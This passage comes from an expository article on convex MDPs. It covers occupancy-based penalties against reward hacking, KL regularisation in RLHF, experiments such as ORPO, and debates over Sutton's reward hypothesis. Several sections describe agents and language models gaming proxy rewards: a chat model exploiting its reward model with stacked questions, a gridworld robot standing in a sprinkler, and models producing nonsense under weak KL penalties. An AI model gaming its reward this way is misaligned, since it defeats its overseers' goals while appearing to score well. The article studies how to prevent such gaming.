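Let r be the true reward, r̃ the proxy and d₀ the trusted policy's occupancy. Each reward is standardised by subtracting its mean under d₀ and dividing by its standard deviation there, σ for the true reward and σ̃ for the proxy. The correlation ρ is the average product of the two standardised rewards under d₀, and Laidlaw and colleagues assume that it is positive. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. An agent that exploits a flaw in the proxy but still improves on the trusted policy doesn't count as reward hacking.

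Their main result is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

(r·d − r·d₀)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) [(r̃·d − r̃·d₀)/σ̃ − √(1−ρ²) √χ²(d‖d₀)].

Here χ²(d‖d₀) is the sum of (d − d₀)²/d₀ over all state-action pairs. The bound applies only if the trusted policy also visits every state-action pair that the agent visits.

To prove it, write z and z̃ for the standardised rewards. Both average zero under d₀, and z̃ − ρz has variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

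(z̃ − ρz)·d = (z̃ − ρz)·(d − d₀) ≤ √(1−ρ²) √χ²(d‖d₀),

and rearranging gives the bound. Nobody can measure the left side of the bound during training, but an agent can maximise the right side. Dropping the constants leaves

r̃·d − λ√χ²(d‖d₀), with λ = σ̃√(1−ρ²).

The square root is a weighted Euclidean distance between d and d₀, so it is convex, and the whole problem is a convex MDP. The distance has a kink at d₀, so the agent gains by leaving the trusted policy only if the proxy rises by more than λ per unit of distance.

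Suppose the trusted policy in the running example has p = 1/2, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 per step in s1 and 0 elsewhere. For p above 1/2, the standardised proxy gain is 1.81(p − ½) and √χ² is 1.90(p − ½). If ρ is above 0.30, the bound is positive and greatest at p = 1. If ρ is below 0.30, any departure from p = 1/2 makes the bound negative, so the agent should keep p = 1/2. This threshold is exact because, at ρ = 0.30, the true reward might be equal in s1 and s2 and lower only in s0, in which case going to s1 more often gains nothing. With a weaker correlation, s2 might be better than s1.

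The guarantee can also be too conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where no policy makes the bound positive, even though some policy improves both rewards. Maximising the bound in these environments prevents reward hacking but brings no improvement.

### Small changes in action, large changes in occupancy

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead. Laidlaw and colleagues use a four-state example to prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

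The agent spends 0.375 of its time in A and 0.375 in B, whatever it does. The true and proxy rewards are both 1 in A and −1 in B. They differ in C, where the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1, and in D, where the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is 1. The agent can move from C to D but not back. The trusted policy makes this move with probability 0.01 at each step, and a new policy with probability 0.02.

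| | Trusted policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving C at each step | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Share of time in C | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Share of time in D | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 0.083 |
| True reward | 0 | −0.083 |

A change of one percentage point in a single action probability increases the time in D by a third. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over time, is 0.0003, so a penalty on it would need a weight above 250 to cancel the gain of 0.083 in proxy reward. The occupancy penalty, with the weight λ from the bound, is 0.145. This is larger than the gain, so the agent keeps the trusted policy.

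In the proof, the discount factor depends on the penalty and is close enough to 1 for the penalty to fail. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an action penalty whose weight suits one environment. But the same failure appears in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, so its action probabilities stayed close to the trusted policy's, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

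### The KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgements of a language model's answers, then fine-tune the language model to score well on it. The state s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token, a word or part of one. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers subtract

β Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s))

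from the reward, where π₀ is the model before this stage of training. The penalty equals −βH(A|S), which is convex in d, minus β Σ d log π₀, which is linear because π₀ is fixed. So the usual fine-tuning objective is a convex MDP.

Engineers can still use ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, because the KL penalty is an average over steps. They add −β log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) to the reward for each token. Like the entropy bonus, this term depends on the current policy, so it is not a scalar Markov reward. It is exactly the negative of the penalty's derivative with respect to the occupancy d(s, a), which makes it the kind of pseudo-reward that policy gradient methods use for any convex objective. Unlike most pseudo-rewards, it can be computed without estimating the occupancy.

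Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which π₀ gives equally often. The reward model scores them 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy gives the first answer with probability e/(1+e), or 0.73. The total reward is then 1 − log(0.73/0.5) = 0.62 for the first answer and 0 − log(0.27/0.5) = 0.62 for the second. The totals are equal, as usual at the optimum, so training a new model with these rewards held fixed would not favor either answer.

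For language models, penalising divergence in actions and penalising divergence in occupancies can be equivalent. If each answer is a single action and the prompts come from a fixed dataset, the model can't affect which states it visits, so the two divergences are equal. Laidlaw and colleagues also consider treating each token as a separate action. They prove that the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the action KLs if the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state.

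In any environment, the occupancy KL is at least the average action KL per step and at most 1/(1−γ) times that average. In the four-state example, it is 44 times the average, and the upper limit is 100 times. Text generation reaches the upper limit because each state contains all the earlier states and actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ once models train on long conversations or with tools. For KL, this depends on what the state includes. If the state is the full transcript, a user's unpredictable replies make no difference, because their probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio d/d₀. The two KLs differ if several histories can lead to the same state, such as the contents of a database the agent edits.

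Training on whole conversations doesn't remove reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a language model trained in conversations with a simulated user, where the reward was the average score of its replies. The reward model could see earlier replies, so it might have penalised repeated habits, such as starting with "Okay". The language model still exploited it, partly with tricks also seen in single-reply training, such as asking several questions at once.

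### Does the occupancy penalty work?

In large environments, the agent has to estimate its occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish state-action pairs that the agent visits from those that the trusted policy visits. The classifier's output gives an estimate of the ratio d/d₀, and the agent receives the reward

r̃ − (λ/√χ²)(d/d₀).

This is again the gradient of the objective. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy.

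They tested it on traffic control, glucose monitoring and three other tasks. In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it. In the RLHF task, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

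| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the trusted policy. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all five tasks and clearly beat the action penalty in glucose monitoring and the tomato gridworld. It achieved more than four fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose monitoring, but only about a ninth in the pandemic task.

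In RLHF, the occupancy and action versions coincide, so the comparison is between χ² and KL. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs, although χ² gave steadier results. χ² should be stricter because, if the new policy is a thousand times as likely as the old one to give some answer, the logarithm in the KL penalty is only 6.9, while the corresponding ratio in χ² is 1,000. A model can therefore produce nonsense with a moderate KL penalty.

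These results show what the penalties can achieve with a well-chosen weight. In practice, designers can't use the true reward to choose the weight, because they would have less need for a proxy if they could measure the true reward.

### How strong should the penalty be?

Sometimes no weight works, because any penalty strong enough to prevent the hack also prevents the improvement the designer wants. Suppose the proxy gives 1 to the trusted policy, 2 to the best policy by true reward, and 5 to the hack. The penalised objective can rank the best policy first only if the hack is more than four times as far from the trusted policy as the best policy is.

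Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked this condition in four gridworlds. In each, they used two divergences and two ways of making the policies random, with ten training runs for each of the 16 combinations. In nine combinations, no weight worked in any run. Only one gridworld had a suitable weight in every run, and only with one of the two ways of randomising. But the test compares only three policies, so another policy with part of the desired improvement might still score best under the penalty.

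Their own method checks experience before the agent learns from it. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It discards the experience if the first copy scores worse than the second by the agent's current estimates. The method needs no trusted policy, but it needs some initial data without hacks. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, it did about as well as training on the true reward.

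Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the trusted policy but change the penalty. Their agent maximises the lowest true reward consistent with the correlation. If r̃ now denotes the standardised proxy, the objective is

ρ r̃·d − √(1−ρ²) √(χ²(d‖d₀) − (r̃·d)²).

The new term under the square root removes the part of the change in occupancy that lies in the direction of the proxy reward. The remainder is still a weighted distance, so this is also a convex MDP, and its objective is again a worst case over infinitely many rewards. In the running example with ρ = 0.5, the guaranteed improvement at p = 1 rises from 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations, the best possible guarantee.

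On versions of the same five tasks, Liu and colleagues' method usually did better than ORPO under the worst reward consistent with the correlation, which their method optimises. ORPO did better on the true reward in traffic, tomato watering and RLHF, helped by a penalty weight chosen using true reward. Liu and colleagues instead chose ρ using worst-case reward, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. In traffic control, they tried nine values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 gave more true reward than the trusted policy.

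### Balancing goals and seeking variety

Other uses start with several goals that the designer can already measure. Sengupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania, study warehouses that store items in containers called totes. Workers and robots free up space by moving items from partly filled totes into others. The agent considers one tote at a time. It can leave the tote alone or send it to a human or robot station, and it chooses whether the tote is emptied or filled there.

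The main reward is the number of totes emptied per hour. Constraints balance the mix of large and small totes and the workload across stations. Fixed weights would make the result sensitive to their values, so Sengupta and colleagues use the game between policies and costs, with deep Q-learning for the policy player. They evaluated the method in simulation.

Other work uses occupancies to find several good solutions to one problem. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy et al., 2022) trains a set of policies to be as far apart as possible in the states they visit, while each stays close to the best achievable reward. In simulated robots, this produced different styles of movement. The reward constraint is linear in each occupancy, but the diversity objective maximises a distance, so the problem as a whole is not a convex MDP.

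In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy and co-authors applied diversity methods to the chess program AlphaZero. They trained a group of players with different styles and chose among the players' suggestions. The group solved twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero alone, and choosing a suitable player for each opening added about 50 points to the group's Elo rating.

*Flow Density Control* (De Santi et al., 2025) applies general utilities to fine-tuning flow and diffusion models, which generate images or molecules by turning random noise into a finished sample over many small steps. The distribution of finished samples takes the place of the occupancy. The objective can reward variety or avoid bad outcomes instead of maximising an average score, and the penalty for leaving the original model need not be a KL divergence. The method optimises this objective through a sequence of ordinary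 fine-tuning tasks, much as a convex MDP can be solved with a changing reward.

### Learning the objective itself

All these methods need someone to write down the objective or supply a trusted policy. Reward learning instead infers the goal from people's behaviour or judgements. Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward learning methods implicitly assume a Markov reward, because their reward models assign a number to each transition. They call for methods that can learn other kinds of objectives.

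Fitting a fixed reward to a convex goal can give the wrong behaviour when the environment changes. In the running example, an observer who assumes a fixed reward infers from an even split that s1 and s2 are equally good, even if the agent is minimising the sum of squares. If the environment then changed so that half of all attempts to reach s2 ended in s1, the original agent would always try for s2, which would restore the even split. An agent trained on the inferred reward would be indifferent between the two states. If it chose at random, it would end up in s1 three quarters of the time, and f would be 0.516 instead of 0.415.

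Many methods allow for randomness by assuming that people choose better options more often but make mistakes. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. An expert who deliberately goes to s1 three times out of four then appears to value s1 more than s2 by log 3, or about 1.1. An agent that maximises this inferred reward without mistakes always goes to s1. If a second action leading to s1 is added, the model also wrongly predicts that the expert will go there six times out of seven, although the expert still wants three out of four.

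People can't express a preference for an even split between s1 and s2 by comparing episodes one pair at a time. Each episode in the running example ends in one of the two states, and someone who wants an even split has no reason to prefer either. However many pairs they compare, their answers will indicate only that the two states are equally good. They would have to compare batches, such as ten episodes that all end in s1 against ten that divide evenly.

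*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok et al., 2024) uses the crowd game to infer concave utilities. It also gives initial results on how much data the inference needs, under smoothness assumptions.

Behaviour in a single environment is consistent with many utilities. Behaviour at p = 1/2 shows only that the utility F is at its maximum there, which is true of negative sum of squares, entropy, the smaller of two people's rewards and a utility that is zero everywhere.

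An observer who can pay the agent a known bonus of b per step in s1 can learn more about F, assuming that the agent maximises F plus the bonus. An agent with the sum-of-squares objective chooses p = ½ + b/3.6, up to the limit of 1, while an agent that maximises state entropy chooses p = 1/(1 + e^(−b)). At b = 1, the sum-of-squares agent goes to s1 with probability 0.78 and the entropy agent with probability 0.73. At b = 2, the sum-of-squares agent always goes to s1, while the entropy agent still goes to s2 about 12% of the time. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of F with respect to p at the agent's choice is −0.9b, so the observer can find the slope at another point by changing the bonus.

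## Does this refute the claim that all goals are reward?

Convex objectives cast doubt on only one of several different claims that go by names like "all goals are reward". An even split between s1 and s2 is a clear goal that no fixed reward can single out, so it looks like a counterexample to the idea that every goal amounts to maximising some reward.

### Three claims about reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) combine this with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, they explain, an agent that could maximise any reward could achieve any goal, so solving reinforcement learning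 would be enough to build AI.

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed a different thesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One well-chosen reward in a rich environment might produce those abilities even if many other goals cannot be expressed as reward, so such a goal is not a direct counterexample to their thesis.

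Zahavy and colleagues, who include Singh, borrowed the phrase for the title of *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, but their result is weaker than either claim. They show that an algorithm that can maximise any given reward can solve a convex MDP if something else keeps choosing new rewards for it. Reward maximisation is therefore enough as a subroutine, but the goal is still f, and Lemma 1 shows that a fixed reward can't always replace f.

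Only Sutton's hypothesis is about the range of possible goals, so the question applies only to it. The hypothesis is trivial unless the reward signal is restricted in some way. If the signal could be any number, a designer could compute −f(d) from the agent's whole policy and give the agent that number as reward, and every goal with a numerical score would count as reward maximization. Bowling and colleagues therefore look for a reward that depends only on the agent's most recent experience.

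### The argument from constraints

Csaba Szepesvári, a co-author of the variational policy gradient paper, used constrained MDPs to challenge the hypothesis in 2020. According to Bowling and colleagues, he argued that a constrained problem cannot in general be solved as an ordinary MDP by merging its rewards into one. The running example becomes such a problem when time in s1 is limited to 0.6, because no fixed penalty reliably leads the agent to the best choice, p = 2/3.

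Skalse and Abate study a constrained objective that ranks policies by one reward until it reaches a threshold, and by a second reward after that. They prove that no single reward gives the same ranking, except in three trivial cases: every policy meets the threshold, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards rank policies identically.

In 2022, Peter Vamplew and co-authors made a related argument against "Reward is enough". According to Subramani and colleagues, the argument is that scalar reward is not sufficient for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence, and that agents need several rewards at once. The results on constraints support the claim about alignment more than the claim about development. An agent with one fixed reward may ignore a limit that people want it to respect, or give up the task, but it could still become highly capable.

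A defender of Sutton's hypothesis can respond that a constrained objective isn't a sensible goal. To assess that response, we need to know what conditions a goal must meet to count as sensible.

### When preferences amount to reward

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences rather than policies. They define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over histories and a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The goal does not depend on the environment, which only limits which lotteries the agent can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some episode length onwards, its lottery is always at least as good. This definition covers discounted, average and episodic reward.

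Four of their axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1−p)C is at least as good as pB + (1−p)C, for any lottery C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
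- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

For example, suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana. By independence, they must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a function u that scores every history, such that one lottery is better than another when its expected score is higher. The change in u at each step already gives a kind of reward. But this reward depends on the entire history, so the agent may need unlimited memory to compute it.

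A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. Let t be a single step, meaning one observation and one action, and let t·A be the lottery A with t added to the start of every history. The axiom requires a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

(t·A + γ(t)B) / (1 + γ(t)) is exactly as good as (t·B + γ(t)A) / (1 + γ(t)).

If γ(t) is 1, both sides are fair coin tosses between two futures, and the agent doesn't care which of the futures has to wait for t. Writing the axiom in terms of u gives

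u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

A shared first step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse their order.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they match the expected sum of some Markov reward, discounted by γ(t). To find the reward, let B be the empty history, which has a score of 0, and set r(t) = u(t). Then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), and applying this repeatedly gives

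u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

The theorem also has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The result neither affirms nor refutes Sutton's hypothesis, but turns it into the question of whether every goal satisfies the axioms.

As Subramani and colleagues point out, the discount here can differ from step to step, whereas a standard MDP has one fixed γ. This lets a discount of zero end an episode, for instance, but it also means that a goal can satisfy all five axioms and still not fit the standard format.

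Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the reward by asking for comparisons between lotteries. It finds the scores of each single step t and of the same step taken twice, then sets γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. This formula divides by zero if the step's reward is zero. For such a step, any history h with a nonzero score gives γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h).

### The axiom that an even split breaks

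A lottery over histories determines the expected visit frequencies, so a convex objective f gives every lottery a score. Preferences based on f are therefore complete and transitive. They are also continuous if f is, but they violate the independence axiom.

In the running example, let X₁ be the history that ends in s1 and X₂ the one that ends in s2. Both score 0.82 on the sum of squares, where lower is better, so they are equally good. Mixing each of them half and half with X₂ leaves X₂ unchanged and turns X₁ into the even split. By independence, the two results should still be equally good, but the even split scores 0.415 and X₂ still scores 0.82.

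The same conflict arises for any goal that strictly prefers an even mixture to both of its parts. Suppose that M = ½A + ½B is better than both A and B, and that A is at least as good as B. If we mix each of them evenly with A, A stays the same and B becomes M. By independence, A is then at least as good as M, which contradicts the assumption that M is better. The argument assigns no numerical values to A, B or M, so no choice of reward or discount can remove the conflict.

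Constraints break independence too. Suppose each step in s1 earns a reward of 1, but the fraction of time spent there can't exceed 0.6. Always going to s2 is then better than always going to s1, which exceeds the limit. If each option is mixed half and half with always going to s2, the preference reverses, because the s1 option now spends only half its time in s1, which respects the limit and earns some reward, while the s2 option still earns nothing.

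Continuity fails in the same example. The policy p = 2/3 is better than p = 0, which is better than p = 1. But p = 2/3 is at the limit, so mixing in any amount of p = 1 makes the result worse than p = 0. No mixture of p = 2/3 and p = 1 is therefore exactly as good as p = 0. Bowling and colleagues argue against both continuity and independence with an example of four histories, but the example contains a slip. They treat one history as breaking the constraint when they argue against continuity, but their argument against independence works only if that history satisfies it.

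Other goals satisfy independence but not temporal γ-indifference. In one example from Abel and colleagues, the agent has to take a different action in each of two states, so its first action determines which action is better in the second state. Temporal γ-indifference doesn't allow the first step to reverse a preference in this way. Adding the first action to the state solves the problem. Adding earlier visits to the state does the same for the goal of visiting states evenly within one episode, which can be expressed as an expected score over histories but makes the value of a visit depend on earlier ones. A larger state doesn't help when the goal is an even split on average, because that goal violates independence.

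This distinction matters for an example about risk from Bowling and colleagues. The agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, here with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The objective is the mean total minus λ times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1, which is better if λ is above 2. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of Markov reward to the fifth axiom and suggest enlarging the state to fix it.

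With a larger state, some reward does make this policy optimal. But the preferences also violate independence, so no such reward can rank all policies correctly. For example, a guaranteed total of 1 is better than a guaranteed total of 0. If we mix each half and half with a guaranteed total of 0, the preference reverses when λ is above 2, because the first mixture scores 0.5 − 0.25λ, which is then negative, and the second still scores 0.

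### Is it irrational to prefer a mixture?

One response is that preferences that break independence are mistakes, so they don't count against the hypothesis. Subramani and colleagues write that if preferences between lotteries ought to satisfy independence and continuity, it is reasonable to wonder whether objectives beyond functions of trajectories offer much.

The even split does look odd from this point of view. However the coin lands, the agent ends up in s1 or s2, which it considers equally good, so no episode turns out better than it would have without the coin. The preference may also seem self-defeating. Suppose the coin has picked s1 but the agent hasn't moved yet. If it then compares going to s1 with tossing again, tossing scores better, so it tosses again, and the same reasoning applies after every toss.

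However, the agent gets stuck only if it ignores the first toss. The objective f applies to the whole policy, so an agent that sticks to its policy has no reason to keep tossing. If it tosses again whatever the first result was, its overall probability of going to s1 is still 1/2, and it gains nothing. If it tosses again only when the coin picks s1, that probability falls to 1/4 and the score worsens from 0.415 to 0.516.

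A preference for mixing also seems reasonable in some cases. The economist Peter Diamond gave a well-known example in 1967. Two people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. Giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other, but tossing a coin seems better than either, because it gives both a chance. The running example has this structure if s1 benefits one person and s2 the other.

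Diamond was responding to John Harsanyi, who had argued in 1955 that a group's preferences should follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate present their theorem on combining rewards as an analogue of Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and covers every lottery over them. Theirs allows infinitely many trajectories but covers only the lotteries that policies can produce. In both settings, a weighted sum can't rank the coin toss above both direct awards.

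Defenders of independence can answer that Diamond's example describes the outcomes too coarsely. Losing a fair draw is different from being passed over, and if the two count as different outcomes, preferring the toss is consistent with independence. An MDP can include this difference by making the coin part of the state. Suppose each episode starts in a heads state or a tails state with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for going to s1 after heads or to s2 after tails. This reward is fixed and Markov, and its only optimal policy splits episodes evenly between s1 and s2.

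For this repair to work, the designer has to know in advance that an even split is best, and another convex goal might need a coin with a different bias. The reward also penalises an agent that goes to s2 after heads and to s1 after tails, although that policy achieves the same split. So the reward leads to one good policy but doesn't express the original goal.

A preference for mixing is easier to defend when one policy controls many runs. Suppose 1,000 survey drones must each choose one of two valleys. If each drone tosses a coin, the fleet will almost certainly split roughly in half, so someone who wants both valleys covered can prefer mixing without liking lotteries for their own sake.

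But this defence also partly supports the reward hypothesis. If the outcome is what the whole fleet does, the goal is the expected score of the pooled visit frequencies, d̂, and this goal satisfies independence. A designer could give the fleet a reward of −f(d̂) after all the flights. For 1,000 drones that toss coins, the expected score is only 0.0004 above the ideal 0.415. The hypothesis then holds for the fleet, provided that the fleet's state includes enough history. It still fails for a single drone, because no reward for its own flight makes tossing a coin better than always choosing the same valley. Whether the even split is a counterexample therefore depends partly on whether the agent is the fleet or a single drone.

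Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways in which people's choices depart from expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave when pursuing a goal is separate from how they would state the goal. This is a good answer when people would correct their choices on reflection. It is less convincing in Diamond's case, because someone can understand the conflict with independence and still think the coin toss is fairer.

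### What Markov rewards leave out

Convex objectives are only one kind of goal that a fixed reward can fail to capture. Abel and colleagues consider a designer who has a task in mind and a learning agent that sees only the reward she gives it. They study three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind, they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

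One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. Any reward that makes both "always left" and "always up" optimal also makes it optimal to go left in some squares and up in others. Another of their examples, in which Alice wants Bob to take a particular action in a state he never reaches, is less worrying. A policy that differs only in that action has the same occupancy, so it has the same value at the start under any reward and the same score under any convex objective. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assumption.

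Abel and colleagues' algorithm finds a suitable reward for a set of acceptable policies as follows:

1. List the "fringe" policies, which are unacceptable but differ from an acceptable policy in only one state's action.
2. Compute the occupancy of every acceptable and fringe policy.
3. Use linear programming to look for a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a lower one, with the largest possible margin.

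If the largest margin isn't positive, no suitable reward exists. Checking the fringe is enough because a policy that strictly beats every policy one change away is optimal. The method relies on rewards that can take any real value. If the designer can choose only from a finite list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard.

They tested a reward from this algorithm in a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and slippery floors. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. With the designed reward, Q-learning soon found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it converged to a slightly different policy.

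A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give a natural class of examples called modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "Always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. That list changes with the environment, so no fixed reward expresses the instruction in all of them. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is meant to work in environments that the designer doesn't fully understand. The even split has a different problem, since no reward selects it even when the designer knows everything about the environment.

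Skalse and Abate also ask whether a new reward can make an agent risk-averse. Economists often model risk aversion as maximising the expected value of a concave function such as log G, where G is here the discounted return of a trajectory under the original reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. So no Markov reward has log G as its return, unless the original reward gives every trajectory the same return.

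For a smooth function φ, the reason is easy to see. If a trajectory starts with step t and the rest of it has return x, its total return is r(t) + γx. For φ of the total to be a return under another reward r′, we need

φ(r(t) + γx) = r′(t) + γφ(x).

Differentiating with respect to x gives φ′(r(t) + γx) = φ′(x), so adding a step at the start never changes the slope of φ. Adding the same step repeatedly moves the return towards r(t)/(1−γ) from any starting x, so the slope must be the same everywhere and φ is a straight line.

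They leave open whether the theorem needs a minimum discount factor, but it does. With γ = 0.1 and three actions with rewards 0, 0.4 and 1, all later rewards together are worth at most about 0.11, so the first step at which two trajectories differ decides which is better. Changing 0.4 to 0.6 preserves the ranking of all trajectories, but the new returns are not a rescaling of the old ones.

### More expressive alternatives

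One way to extend scalar reward is to use several rewards, together called a vector reward, and count a policy as acceptable if the expected total of each reward reaches its own lower limit. Subramani and colleagues report that Shuwa Miura gave necessary and sufficient conditions for describing a set of policies this way. Miura found that vector rewards can express more than scalar ones, but not everything.

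In the running example, the policies with p between 0.25 and 0.75 are those that spend at least 0.225 of their time in s1 and at least 0.225 in s2. Two rewards with lower limits are therefore enough to describe this set, although no single reward separates these policies from the rest. But no number of rewards with lower limits can describe the opposite set, with p at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Each limit is linear in d, so if two policies satisfy all the limits, every mixture of them does too.

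Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms for stating a goal, which gives 289 ordered pairs. By their definition, one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can reproduce all the rankings of stationary policies that the other can produce. The table lists some of the formalisms, each with a goal it cannot express.

| Formalism | Score of a policy | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
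| Markov reward | Expected discounted reward | Taking different actions in two states |
| Reward machine | The same, but the reward also depends on a finite memory | Some preferences that jump as soon as a probability rises above zero |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a true-or-false statement about the trajectory holds | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
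| Limit average reward | Long-run reward per step | Differences that occur only early on |
| Function of trajectories | Expected value of any function of the whole trajectory | Reaching a goal with probability at least 1/2, with no credit for exceeding it |
| Function of occupancy | Any function of d | Strict priorities between goals |

Functions of occupancy are near the top of the ordering. For stationary policies, they are exactly as expressive as functions of the full probability distribution over trajectories, because two stationary policies with the same occupancy take the same actions in every state they visit and so produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. Functions of several expected returns are equally expressive if there is one reward for each combination of state, action and next state. Even a problem with ten states and four actions would need 400 rewards.

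A function of occupancy cannot express strict priorities because it gives each policy a single number. Suppose any gain in safety, however small, matters more than any gain in speed. Each level of safety would then need its own interval of scores to distinguish policies that are equally safe but differ in speed. These intervals could not overlap. There can be uncountably many levels of safety, but the number line contains only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

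Convex MDPs also require the function to be convex, which rules out more goals. A convex function can't make two policies equally good and their mixture worse than both, so it can't express the goal of going mostly to s1 or mostly to s2 but not dividing visits evenly between them. The threshold goal in the table doesn't fit either if all policies below 1/2 have to be equally bad. A softer version fits because max(0, ½ − p) is convex, where p is the probability of reaching the goal. It makes all policies above 1/2 equally good, but below 1/2 it still makes policies better as they get closer to the threshold.

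Occupancy functions also rank high partly because the comparison considers only stationary policies. In the earlier example, an agent that tossed a coin once had the same occupancy as one that tossed it at every step. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its previous action would give the first agent more reward, but every function of d scores the two equally. Subramani and colleagues leave a full comparison for policies with memory to future work. They also didn't study how hard each formalism is to optimise, which matters as much as expressiveness to someone training an agent.

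Mutti and colleagues assess convex objectives on the three kinds of task that Abel and colleagues defined. They find that these objectives help mainly with ranking policies. They help much less with ranking trajectories, because they depend only on expected frequencies. Mutti and colleagues' finite-trials objective scores each episode separately, so it can prefer a balanced episode to an unbalanced one. But over a single episode it can't rank a mixture of policies above every policy in the mixture, because a policy's score is then only the average of its trajectories' scores.
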